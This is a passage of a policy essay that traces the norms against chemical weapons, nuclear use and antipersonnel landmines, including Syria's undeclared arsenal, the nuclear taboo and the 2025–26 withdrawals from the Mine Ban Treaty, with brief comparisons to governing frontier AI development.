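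People later treated the restraint as a precedent, whatever had first caused it. At a Senate hearing about Iraq, someone remarked that gas must be reprehensible because even Hitler had not used it in the war, though nobody present knew why he hadn't. In an interview for BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Price argued that people got used to pictures of bombed cities but never to pictures of civilians choking on gas.

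### From Iraq to a complete ban

Iraq denied using gas until 1988, the last year of its war with Iran. Its leaders then admitted it, said that they supported the general rule against it, and claimed a right to defend their territory. The foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told his critics that they lived on "a civilized continent" and saw the matter differently. Iraq was claiming an exception to the rule without attacking the rule itself. Price and Tannenwald contrast this with Germany in 1915 and Senator Reed in the 1920s, who had said that gas was no worse than other weapons, or even better.

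By then the debate was shifting from the use of chemical weapons to their possession. Several Arab governments asked why they should give up chemical weapons while Israel and the great powers kept nuclear ones. Their question challenged the fairness of the ban, but it also put gas in the same class as nuclear weapons, which did little to make its use more acceptable.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, banned possession as well. Members must declare their stockpiles and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. The convention also closed the kind of loophole that Germany had found in 1915, because it covers any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxic effects. In February 2026, five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei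 Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a frog toxin. The OPCW's head replied that such a poisoning counts as chemical weapons use whether the toxin comes from a frog or a laboratory.

Members finished destroying all declared stockpiles in July 2023, as the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) announced. No earlier agreement on gas had led states to destroy any weapons. But the declared stockpiles did not include every chemical weapon. Syria had hidden part of its arsenal. In November 2026, China complained that Japan had missed its deadlines for destroying the chemical weapons it had abandoned in China, according to the Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026).

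### Syria's two arsenals

In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Price (2013) observed in *The World's Red Line* that gas had moved foreign governments to act when more than 100,000 casualties in the same war had not. The United States threatened air strikes, and in September Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared, and other countries helped destroy the chemicals it gave up. President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons afterward, as Koblentz (2026) recounts in *Chemical Security Is National Security*. In 2018 the OPCW's members authorized its staff to identify the perpetrators in Syria, and in 2021 they suspended some of Syria's rights in the organization. In January 2026 investigators found reasonable grounds to believe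 that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one gas cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people.

Inspectors learned much more after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government let them in. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reported in May that they had found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. More than 100 sites might have been part of the program, besides the 26 Syria had declared. Inspectors had resolved seven of the 26 problems they had raised with Syria's declarations since 2014. By August, OPCW teams had verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

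Even a willing government could not guarantee a full accounting. In January 2026 inspectors went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders. They had asked the authorities to keep the cylinders in place, but somebody had removed them a month earlier, reportedly to a scrapyard. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Arms Control Today that he did not expect a completely accurate declaration (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

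### Accusations over Ukraine and Sudan

The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) said in March that allegations against both sides in Ukraine were still increasing. On three visits at Ukraine's request, OPCW experts confirmed that several battlefield samples contained CS, a tear gas that police may use but that the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids as a method of warfare. The visits did not establish who had used it. Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic use, and Britain's *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (Rampling) said that Ukraine had reported more than 10,000 breaches since 2022. Russia has also asked for an OPCW visit.

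Whether the norm against chemical weapons covers tear gas has long been disputed. The United States used tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam and insisted that this was not chemical warfare. The Chemical Weapons Convention now bans tear gas as a method of warfare. If armies routinely use it anyway, the norm could shrink to cover only lethal gas without anyone proposing the change.

Sudan's army is accused of using chlorine against the Rapid Support Forces, its opponent in the civil war. Harding (2026), in *Former investigators have 'every reason to believe' chemical weapons were used*, reported that the case concerning a 2024 attack on the Al-Jaili refinery was very strong but circumstantial. Four countries put formal questions to Sudan under the convention, and Canada told the OPCW's council that the answers were unsatisfactory. The OPCW had made no finding by March 2026. Its head said no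 member had submitted a sufficiently substantiated request and that his staff could not act on their own initiative.

### What a denial is worth

In November 2026 Sudan's delegation said that it was firmly committed to the Chemical Weapons Convention and that a national committee was checking the allegations, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026). Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, had read similar statements about Syria as a sign that the taboo was strong, because both sides denied using gas, which implied that no government could admit using it and still expect to be accepted as legitimate.

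Germany publicly defended its use of gas in 1915. A government that did so today would give up the option of denial, which even Assad found useful. Governments may deny using gas only to avoid air strikes or sanctions, but that still means they expect punishment from countries that the attack did not harm, as happens when people enforce a norm.

However, denials show that people still care about a norm, not that it changes what armies do. After Price wrote in October 2013, Assad's forces went on using gas for years while his government continued to deny it. A government risks little by issuing a denial that nobody can disprove.

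Whether violators are punished is a better guide to a norm's survival, because Panke and Petersohn found that norms disappear when first violators go unpunished and others copy them. The record of punishment is mixed. Britain has imposed sanctions on Russia's chemical troops and a supplier of gas grenades, according to Lillie in Britain's *Statement to the 109th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. In 2025 Russia failed for the third time running to win a seat on the OPCW's council, according to Particle News's *Ukraine, Slovakia, Slovenia win OPCW council seats as Russia loses bid again*. Sudan will lose its seat in 2027. This may be ordinary rotation, since Rwanda is losing its seat at the same time, though allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (2026) presented it as a rebuff. None of these penalties is as severe as the threat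 of air strikes in 2013.

The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) expressed great concern about the growing number of allegations of chemical weapons use worldwide. Some of the growth may occur because warring parties gain from making such accusations, whether or not they are true. It would be a worse sign for the norm if a government began to argue openly for using gas.

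### What inspection added

Stigma alone had left large stockpiles in place for decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention eliminated nearly all of them, so a government that wanted to return to gas warfare on the scale of 1915 would first have to rebuild a chemical weapons industry in secret. Inspectors also gave other governments findings that did not come from a rival's intelligence service. After Assad's government, which had violated the convention, fell, its successors in Syria still had a duty to declare and destroy what he had hidden.

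Inspectors relied at first on Syria's own declaration of its chemical weapons, and for eleven years they could document gaps in it but couldn't prove what Syria had omitted. Destroying sarin also couldn't prevent attacks with chlorine, which industry makes everywhere for ordinary purposes. The OPCW's standing authority to name perpetrators covers only Syria, and its members would have to vote to extend it to Ukraine or Sudan.

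AI developers in some ways resemble Syria in 2013 more than a country whose stockpile inspectors have counted. Under most frontier safety policies, outsiders learn only what the company decides to disclose, and the chips and data centers that could train a forbidden model also train permitted ones. An AI inspectorate would need the right to inspect sites without an invitation. It would also need a reliable budget, which the OPCW cannot take for granted. Koblentz reported that by October 2026 the United States had stopped funding work to find and destroy chemical weapons.

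## Nuclear non-use: what the archives show

The norm against using poison gas has a long record of violations, but nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The best evidence of why comes from occasions when leaders considered using one. Political scientist Nina Tannenwald studied these occasions in the United States, which has seriously considered or threatened nuclear use more often than any other country.

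Deterrence explains some cases of restraint poorly. Britain did not use nuclear weapons against Argentina in 1982, and the Soviet Union did not use them to avoid defeat in Afghanistan, though neither opponent could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons have also attacked countries that had them, apparently expecting no nuclear response.

In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald set out what officials would say in private under two explanations of nuclear non-use. If only material interests mattered, they would talk about targets, stockpiles, escalation and retaliation. If a taboo mattered, they would also mention a prohibition, either because they believed in it or because nuclear use would provoke a backlash from others who did. Tannenwald argued that the overall pattern of restraint makes no sense without the taboo, but did not claim that the taboo was the only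 cause, or even the main one.

### Japan, 1945

No other country had an atomic bomb in 1945, so the United States did not have to fear nuclear retaliation. President Truman's advisers hardly debated whether to use the bomb. They had expected to drop it on Germany, and when Germany surrendered first, they turned to Japan. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that the bomb had seemed "as legitimate as any other" explosive weapon. A firebombing raid on Tokyo in March had already killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, more than died immediately at Hiroshima. A few officials and scientists objected to using the bomb without warning, but they had little influence.

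With no taboo against its use and no fear of retaliation, the United States used the atomic bomb twice in three days. Truman then ordered a halt and told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

### Korea, 1950–53

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 but could do little to the United States with it, and American leaders thought the Soviets would avoid a world war. When Chinese troops entered Korea in late 1950 and threatened to defeat the American-led forces, Truman's military chiefs gave practical reasons against using atomic bombs: the stockpile was small, it might be needed in Europe, and Korea had few good targets. But officers tended to find suitable targets only if they wanted to use the bomb. A State Department official warned that the world saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning," even if ordinary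 bombing could achieve the same military results.

President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to be free to use atomic weapons. At a meeting in March 1953, his first year in office, he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" around them "would have to be destroyed." Dulles also said at the meeting that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb." The government kept that remark secret until 1996.

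In May the National Security Council approved a contingency plan to attack China if peace talks failed. American forces would drive Chinese soldiers out of their dug-in positions with mustard gas, then hit them with atomic weapons. China agreed to acceptable terms a few weeks later.

The Korean War is strong evidence that a stigma against using nuclear weapons existed, because officials who wanted to get rid of it complained about it in secret. It is weaker evidence that the stigma decided the outcome, since China's timing also mattered. The plan suggests that American restraint with gas in Korea was less secure than it looked.

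### Vietnam

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation played very little part in American nuclear restraint in Vietnam. Officials did worry about a wider war with China, though the military chiefs rated that risk lower than civilian leaders did.

Many of those civilians had come to see nuclear use as wrong. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, said in a 1964 discussion that he could not imagine a case in which they would consider it. In 1967 an aide listed seven ways to speed up progress in the war. The last, which the aide marked "virtually unthinkable," was to use small nuclear weapons to turn part of North Vietnam into a wasteland.

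Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, met the same resistance in 1965 when he described to State Department planners a weapon that would use a nuclear explosion to produce only conventional effects on the target. They opposed it unanimously, and also rejected a version in which the explosion would take place in the United States. Concern about civilian deaths in Vietnam cannot explain the second rejection, so the planners seem to have objected to the nuclear explosion itself.

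President Nixon had fewer scruples about using nuclear weapons. In 1969 his adviser Henry Kissinger helped plan Operation Duck Hook, a massive attack on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon canceled it after large antiwar protests that October. Kissinger later denied that the government had ever considered using nuclear weapons in a concrete crisis, but Tannenwald thought his denial was overstated.

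Some of the evidence from Vietnam comes from memoirs and interviews from long afterward, when former officials had reason to present themselves as principled. The 1967 memo does not have this problem. Nixon's case suggests that a taboo can restrain a leader who does not share it, as long as enough other people do.

### The 1991 Gulf War

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, though it might have used chemical ones. When Dick Cheney, the defense secretary, asked about nuclear options in October 1990, General Colin Powell replied, "Let's not even think about nukes." John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that." Military planners studied some options, but political leaders never debated them.

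In December 1990, President George H. W. Bush decided not to retaliate with nuclear or chemical weapons even if Iraq used gas, but his officials still hinted in public that the United States might. If fear of nuclear retaliation kept Iraq from using gas against the coalition, Iraq was deterred by a threat Bush had already decided not to carry out.

The Gulf War is the easiest of the four cases to explain without a taboo, because the coalition could win with conventional weapons. Tannenwald accepted this but argued that the United States had developed such good alternatives partly because nuclear weapons had become unacceptable. The taboo may also have drawn attention away from other kinds of destruction. Conventional bombing wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, which indirectly caused many civilian deaths.

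All four cases are American, and an open democracy may be unusually sensitive to public disapproval. Evidence from other countries is thinner. The historian Avner Cohen found that Israeli leaders were reluctant to consider nuclear use during the 1967 and 1973 wars, partly for moral reasons. Pakistan rejected India's proposal that both countries promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

### How the stigma arose without a treaty

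Finnemore and Sikkink thought new norms usually need written international rules before they spread. The nuclear powers have never accepted a general ban on using nuclear weapons, and the United States resisted one throughout the Cold War. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) traces the taboo on nuclear use to protesters, countries without nuclear weapons, Soviet propaganda and some American decisions.

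In 1945 people could have come to see the bomb either as a larger explosive or as something like poison gas. The War Department played down reports of radiation sickness in Japan, apparently because it feared the comparison with gas. But Truman refused to give the military custody of the bombs, placing them under a civilian agency instead. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons. In 1948 another UN commission put atomic, radiological, biological and lethal chemical weapons into a single category, "weapons of mass destruction," so even a small atomic weapon was in the same class as one that could destroy a city.

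Public protest came later. In 1950 some 500 million people signed a communist-led petition against the bomb. The Soviet Union had a strategic interest in the campaign because it relied less on nuclear weapons than the United States did. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test spread fear of radioactive fallout. Doctors, scientists, churches and housewives joined the protests, and some activists sailed into test zones. From the mid-1950s most Americans opposed using nuclear weapons first, well before most of their leaders did.

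Eisenhower's government tried to reverse the trend. In October 1953 it adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions," and it supplied NATO with small nuclear weapons for battlefield use. Dulles argued publicly that such weapons need not cause vast destruction. The campaign failed, and in 1958 Eisenhower conceded that perhaps two-thirds of the world and half of Americans opposed his policy of relying on nuclear weapons, even in local wars.

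Governments then adopted restrictions that supported the taboo. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain paused nuclear tests in 1958 and banned atmospheric tests in 1963. American officials gave up plans to use nuclear explosions for industrial purposes, partly because people might get used to them. In 1978 President Carter shelved the neutron bomb, which was designed to release more radiation with less blast, after protesters argued that it would make nuclear war easier to start.

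Luck also helped. Few countries could build nuclear weapons at first, so the taboo had time to develop. Tannenwald thought it might never have formed if Eisenhower had been president before Truman. Eisenhower even authorized commanders to use nuclear weapons in emergencies when they could not reach him, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?*

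### Deterrence, tradition or taboo

Deterrence explains well why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other once both could retaliate, but it does not explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam. The political scientists T. V. Paul and Scott Sagan offer another account, in which non-use is a "tradition" based mainly on prudence. Leaders hold back because they fear the long-term consequences of setting a precedent, whether or not they think nuclear use is wrong.

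The difference between a tradition and a taboo matters most after a violation, because a tradition can collapse once somebody breaks it, while a taboo can survive and even grow stronger if others condemn the violator. Tannenwald replied to Sagan that leaders had described non-use as an obligation, and she found little sign that they worried about precedents before the 1960s. She conceded that the nuclear taboo is more fragile than the incest taboo, which survives frequent violations.

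Both accounts fit part of the record. Eisenhower and Nixon calculated the political cost of nuclear use, as prudent leaders would, but that cost existed largely because other people thought nuclear use was wrong. McNamara and some of his colleagues seem to have shared that belief. Historians cannot observe a Cold War without the stigma, so they cannot be sure how much difference it made. Survey experiments suggest that many ordinary Americans would accept nuclear use in some circumstances.

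### What smaller, more accurate weapons might change

In *Nuclear Shibboleths*, Goddard and Larkin (2025) argue that "deterrence" combines two mechanisms, cost and credibility. Leaders may hold back because retaliation would be catastrophic (cost) or because they believe the opponent would carry it out (credibility). Eisenhower threatened the Soviet Union with massive retaliation, which would have been devastating, but critics doubted that he would follow through in a small crisis because doing so could be suicidal.

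The two mechanisms lead to different predictions about low-yield, accurate weapons. A Minuteman III missile delivers a 300-kiloton warhead that typically lands within 120 to 200 meters of its target. The newer B61-12 bomb can be set as low as 0.3 kilotons and may land within five meters. Goddard and Larkin cite one estimate that an American attack on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people if it used Minuteman missiles, but perhaps as few as 700 if it used precise weapons.

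| Why leaders hold back | Effect if precise weapons spread |
|---|---|
| Cost of retaliation | Use becomes more likely, because both the attack and the reply might do less damage |
| Credibility of retaliation | Use becomes less likely, because a limited reply is easier to believe |
| Taboo on all nuclear weapons | Little change, or continued restraint |
| Duty to spare civilians | Use becomes more likely, because fewer civilians might die |
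| Outcome of arguments over which norm applies | Uncertain |

The prediction about credibility has an exception for very accurate weapons. They might tempt one side to destroy the other's arsenal in a surprise attack, and the other side might strike first to avoid losing its weapons.

Opponents of nuclear weapons may also have weakened their own case by often condemning the weapons for killing indiscriminately. Supporters of precise weapons can answer that newer nuclear weapons do not, and that the important distinction is therefore between precise and imprecise weapons rather than nuclear and conventional ones. Goddard and Larkin stress that any nuclear weapon used on a city would still cause enormous harm.

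Their predictions come from theory, and no war has tested them. The planners who rejected Cohen's proposals in 1965 behaved as the taboo account predicts, and so did the public in the neutron bomb dispute. But leaders who have never seen a nuclear explosion, and whose advisers tell them that few civilians would die, might not react the same way.

### Threats, tests and the end of New START

Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Vladimir Putin has used nuclear threats to discourage American and European support for it. He has warned that Russia would use nuclear weapons to protect "the existence of the Russian state, our sovereignty and independence." The taboo concerns use, so these threats do not violate it, and American presidents have made nuclear threats too. Putin is also claiming an exception that was already disputed. In 1996 the World Court found nuclear use generally unlawful but could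 not decide whether it would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. But Tannenwald warned in 2005 that relying on nuclear threats could weaken the taboo, and repeated threats may make nuclear use seem more normal.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It limited how many each side could deploy but did not restrict their use, so its expiry removes a barrier to an arms race more directly than a barrier to nuclear war. However, Tannenwald counted arms control agreements among the supports of the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

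The norm against testing is under more immediate strain. In 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) noted that the Energy Department normally does this work, and that it was unclear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile tests. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) reported that specialists expected other countries to follow if the United States resumed explosive testing, which would help those countries catch up in nuclear knowledge.

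In September 2026, Russia's foreign ministry called Trump's order a direct threat to the nuclear testing moratorium, according to the state broadcaster RT en Español's *Rusia ante preparativos de EE.UU. para ensayos nucleares* (2026). The ministry said Russia would keep its own moratorium, in place since 1990, but would respond if others tested. The testing moratorium therefore looks like a reciprocal arrangement that one open violation could end.

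A hidden violation would be harder to deal with. The United States has accused China of a very small nuclear test in June 2020, but the monitoring data are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would let inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice. It has 188 signatories but has not taken effect because the United States and eight other countries have not ratified it.

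### Which of these conditions exist in AI

Everyone would know if a state used a nuclear weapon in war, and nobody could plausibly call it something else. A dangerous training run is more like a very small nuclear test, because even outsiders who detect it may disagree about whether it broke the norm. A developer could also break the norm gradually, through a series of models that each seem only slightly riskier than the last.

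AI has also had no event like Hiroshima, a first use that everyone recognizes and can picture. Hiroshima did not produce a norm of restraint by itself. About 86 percent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings soon afterward, and the stigma developed through years of protest and diplomacy, helped by fear of fallout, which threatened people far from any war. A serious AI accident might likewise not produce the norm some people expect unless campaigners persuade the public that it resulted from a kind of system nobody should build, and not just from one company's mistake.

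Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and even fewer developers build frontier AI. Members of a small group can watch one another more easily, but Tannenwald pointed out that such a group is also less able to contain the damage when a member breaks a norm. AI capabilities, however, spread far faster than nuclear weapons.

Frontier AI developers also give up more through restraint than nuclear-armed states do. A state gets much of what it wants from its nuclear weapons, mainly deterrence, without ever using them, but a developer gets little revenue from a model that it never trains or releases.

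## Landmines: a fast-spreading ban and the withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

In 1990 most armies treated antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close, as standard equipment. In December 1997, 122 governments signed a treaty banning them. Membership grew to 166 states before five left in the winter of 2025–26.

### How campaigners made mines hard to defend

Six aid and human rights organizations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Richard Price, the political scientist who traced the stigma against gas, studied the campaign in a 1998 article, *Reversing the Gun Sights*. He wanted to know how private groups could change weapons policy, on which governments usually listen to their armies.

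The campaigners had facts that governments lacked. Surgeons and mine-clearers in Cambodia, Afghanistan and Angola saw the victims, and the Red Cross and aid groups used their records to estimate that mines killed or maimed about 2,000 people a month. Most were civilians, and many were hurt years after the fighting ended. Some of the campaign's other numbers were poor, including an often repeated estimate of more than 100 million mines in the ground, which was probably far too high.

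Campaigners also linked mines to a rule that governments already accepted, that armies must distinguish between soldiers and civilians. Mines cannot make that distinction, so governments only had to admit that a familiar weapon violated the rule, without adopting a new principle. Price called this technique "grafting."

Campaigners for the ban asked governments to explain publicly why they needed mines. This reversed the usual burden of proof, under which people who want to ban a weapon have to show that armies can manage without it. Many governments had never examined whether they needed mines. According to the Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Mine Convention Withdrawals* (2025), a 1996 Red Cross study found no evidence that antipersonnel mines were indispensable or of high military value. Also in 1996, a group of retired American generals, including Norman Schwarzkopf,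 publicly supported a ban.

Officials and celebrities also helped spread the argument. Senator Patrick Leahy had already persuaded Congress in 1992 to suspend American exports of mines, and Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through a partly cleared minefield in Angola in January 1997.

In *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, Krause (2014) compared campaigns against several kinds of weapons and concluded that success depends on uncertainty among policymakers, a chance to reframe the issue, substantial resources and strategic partners. The landmine campaign had all of these. It was also well timed, because the end of the Cold War had made a large land war in Europe seem remote, so states seemed to lose little by giving up mines.

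### A treaty written without the great powers

Governments first discussed mines under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them could block a ban. A review conference that ended in May 1996 produced only new restrictions on how armies could use mines.

Canada then invited governments that favored a ban to a conference in Ottawa in October 1996. On the last day, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by inviting them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. The negotiations that followed became known as the Ottawa process. Governments had to endorse the goal of a ban before they could take part fully, which kept out those that would have weakened it. When the United States joined the final talks in Oslo in September 1997 and asked for an exception for Korea, the others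 refused.

Members of the resulting treaty may not use, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They must also destroy their stockpiles and clear their minefields. The treaty does not cover mines designed to destroy vehicles.

| Date | Governments | What they had done |
|---|---|---|
| May 1996 | About 40 | Called for a ban |
| October 1996 | 50 | Taken full part in the first Ottawa conference |
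| May 1997 | About 60 | Declared support for a ban |
| June 1997 | 97 | Signed a declaration in Brussels supporting the treaty |
| December 1997 | 122 | Signed the treaty |
| June 2025 | 166 | Joined the treaty |

The figures fit the claim that norms tip at about a third of states. Support grew by about 20 governments in the year before May 1997, when it reached that level, and by about 60 in the next seven months. But Finnemore and Sikkink used this case to form their hypothesis, so the case cannot also confirm it. Axworthy's deadline is another explanation for the acceleration, since a government that intended to sign had to say so by December. The rows also count different acts, and attending a conference is easier than signing a treaty.

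### Praise instead of shame

*Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (Petrova, 2019) examines the landmine treaty and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Petrova argues that both norms began to cascade earlier than theory predicts, and for different reasons than it gives. In this account, governments joined early because they wanted to be seen as leaders and campaigners encouraged them with public praise, not because they were copying their peers or escaping criticism.

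This may explain why opposition from great powers did so little harm to the ban. Petrova goes further and argues that a norm can spread quickly because great powers oppose it. A middle-sized country could distinguish itself more by leading a treaty the United States had rejected than by following the United States into one. Jody Williams, the campaign's coordinator, said the treaty showed that small and middle powers could work with civil society, according to Santa Clara University's *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*.

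Praise probably works better for getting governments to join a treaty than for keeping them in it, because they get most of the praise when they sign and much less for remaining members twenty years later.

### What the outsiders did

The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but for most of the next quarter century the United States behaved much like a member. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) notes that the country produced no new antipersonnel mines and used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. It exported none until 2024 and led the world in funding mine clearance.

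American restraint is the best evidence that the norm influenced countries outside the treaty, but the treaty cannot explain all of it. Congress had suspended landmine exports five years before the treaty existed. American forces also spent most of this period on the offensive against weaker opponents, so they had less need for mines, which mainly help defenders.

Russia and China announced limits on their exports of antipersonnel mines in the mid-1990s, mainly for mines that are hard to detect or do not destroy themselves. China has not fought a major war since, so nobody knows how it would behave in one. The norm did not visibly restrain Russia in its war in Ukraine. Russia has the world's largest stockpile of antipersonnel mines, according to ICDS, an Estonian defense think tank, and its dense minefields helped stop a Ukrainian offensive in 2023.

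American restraint has since weakened. In late 2024 President Biden's government announced that it would send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, as a "limited exception" to its policy. On December 2, 2025, Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, canceled Biden's restrictions on American use. The new policy has no geographic limits and lets commanders decide when to use mines that deactivate themselves after a set time. The treaty bans these mines too.

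### Five withdrawals

Lithuania was the first country to leave a treaty of this kind. It gave notice in 2024 that it was quitting the cluster munitions ban, and it left in March 2025. Responsible Statecraft's *What use is a mine ban treaty* argues that other governments learned from the muted response of Lithuania's allies that leaving would have few consequences for them.

On March 18, 2025, the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the landmine treaty as well. They said the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and their armies needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" (Liang, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*, 2025). Finland made the same decision in April. A withdrawal takes effect six months after a state gives notice. Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) lists the dates of notice. Poland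 was the last to leave, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

| Country | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | July 10, 2025 | January 10, 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | August 20, 2025 | February 20, 2026 |

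No country had left the treaty before, although Eritrea gave notice in 2023 and reversed the decision within months. Lebanon has since joined, so the treaty had 162 members in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) reports that Finland had destroyed a million mines by 2015 and Poland more than a million by 2016. Finland, Poland and Lithuania now plan to make new ones. Destroying a stockpile delays a return to mines, but new mines are cheap and simple to produce.

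The other members objected mildly. At their annual meeting in Geneva in December 2025, they expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this response was too weak.

### Why Ukraine could not leave

Ukraine joined the treaty in 2005 and still had about 4.3 million Soviet-era mines in late 2024. Its forces have used antipersonnel mines since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, according to Human Rights Watch. The government at first responded with denial, as violators of a norm often do. In 2024 it said that it was complying fully with the treaty and that prosecutors were investigating alleged use by its own troops. In July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation.

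Ukraine chose suspension because the treaty prevented it from withdrawing during the war. Under Article 20, a member that withdraws must explain its reasons, but the treaty sets no standard for them. If the member is at war when the six-month notice period ends, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war is over. Without this rule, governments could accept the ban in peacetime, when they had no use for mines, and drop it once they wanted to use them in a war.

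The treaty has no clause about suspension, so Ukraine appealed to general international law. Its foreign ministry argued that the circumstances of the war "did not exist and could not have been foreseen" when Ukraine joined. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the change radically transforms the state's obligations.

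ICDS finds Ukraine's argument that the war was an unforeseen circumstance hard to sustain, because the treaty exists to restrain armies in war. Members also promise never to use mines "under any circumstances" and may not attach reservations. Ukraine was fighting a country that had not joined the treaty. According to Responsible Statecraft, negotiators in 1997 rejected a proposal to let members suspend the treaty in that situation.

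At least ten governments, including France, Norway and the United Kingdom, sent the UN formal objections or other statements of opposition. States at the Geneva meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation." No court has ruled on whether the treaty can be suspended, and Ukraine has not accepted the meeting's position.

The same rule was designed to keep members in the treaty during a war, but it gave the countries that most feared one a reason to leave early. This helps explain why the other five left when they did. ICDS argues that they saw that Ukraine could not legally leave and withdrew while they still could.

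### Decay, or a dangerous neighbor

One reading of these events is that the norm against landmines is decaying. Members have left the treaty for the first time and faced little punishment, three of those that left plan to produce mines, and the United States has dropped its own restrictions. Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, which are not members, have also laid new mines.

On another reading, the norm is sound but fails where a member faces a hostile neighbor that never joined. All five countries that left border Russia, as does Ukraine. Sean Watts, a law professor at West Point, writes for the Lieber Institute that the Baltic states and Poland did not seem to face a serious threat of invasion when they joined. He considers their withdrawals normal, because governments have always balanced humanity against military need and are entitled to change their minds. The United States used similar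 reasoning when it stayed out from the start because of North Korea.

A hostile neighbor makes withdrawal more likely but not inevitable, and two countries fit this explanation badly. Norway also borders Russia, but it has remained a member and urged the others to reconsider. Its border with Russia is short and lies in the Arctic, which may explain the difference. Lebanon joined even though Israel, which has invaded it several times, has not. It may have joined because it has suffered greatly from mines that Israel laid.

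Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, ten percent more than in 2024, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). This increase does not establish whether the ban is weakening, because Myanmar, which had the most casualties, never joined the treaty, and the sharp rise in Syria came largely from people returning home to old minefields.

Better evidence would come from countries that don't border Russia. A former British defense secretary has endorsed a report urging the United Kingdom to leave, and fear of a Russian army at the border could not explain a British withdrawal. How the five behave will also matter. The Baltic states plan to lay antipersonnel mines only if fighting begins. If they keep to that and rejoin once the threat from Russia recedes, their withdrawal will have been a temporary exception made in an emergency. The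 norm will have decayed if they export mines or lay them in peacetime.

How governments justify leaving also matters. Estonia told the UN that it was leaving under "exceptional circumstances," which implies that the ban should normally apply. It would be a worse sign if governments began to describe mines as ordinary weapons again.

For now, proximity to Russia explains the five withdrawals better than a general decay of the norm does, because every country that has left the treaty borders Russia. It does not explain the American reversal, since Hegseth's policy removed geographic limits on landmine use altogether. That reversal is the strongest evidence of decay so far, although the United States never joined the treaty.

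### What AI campaigners could copy

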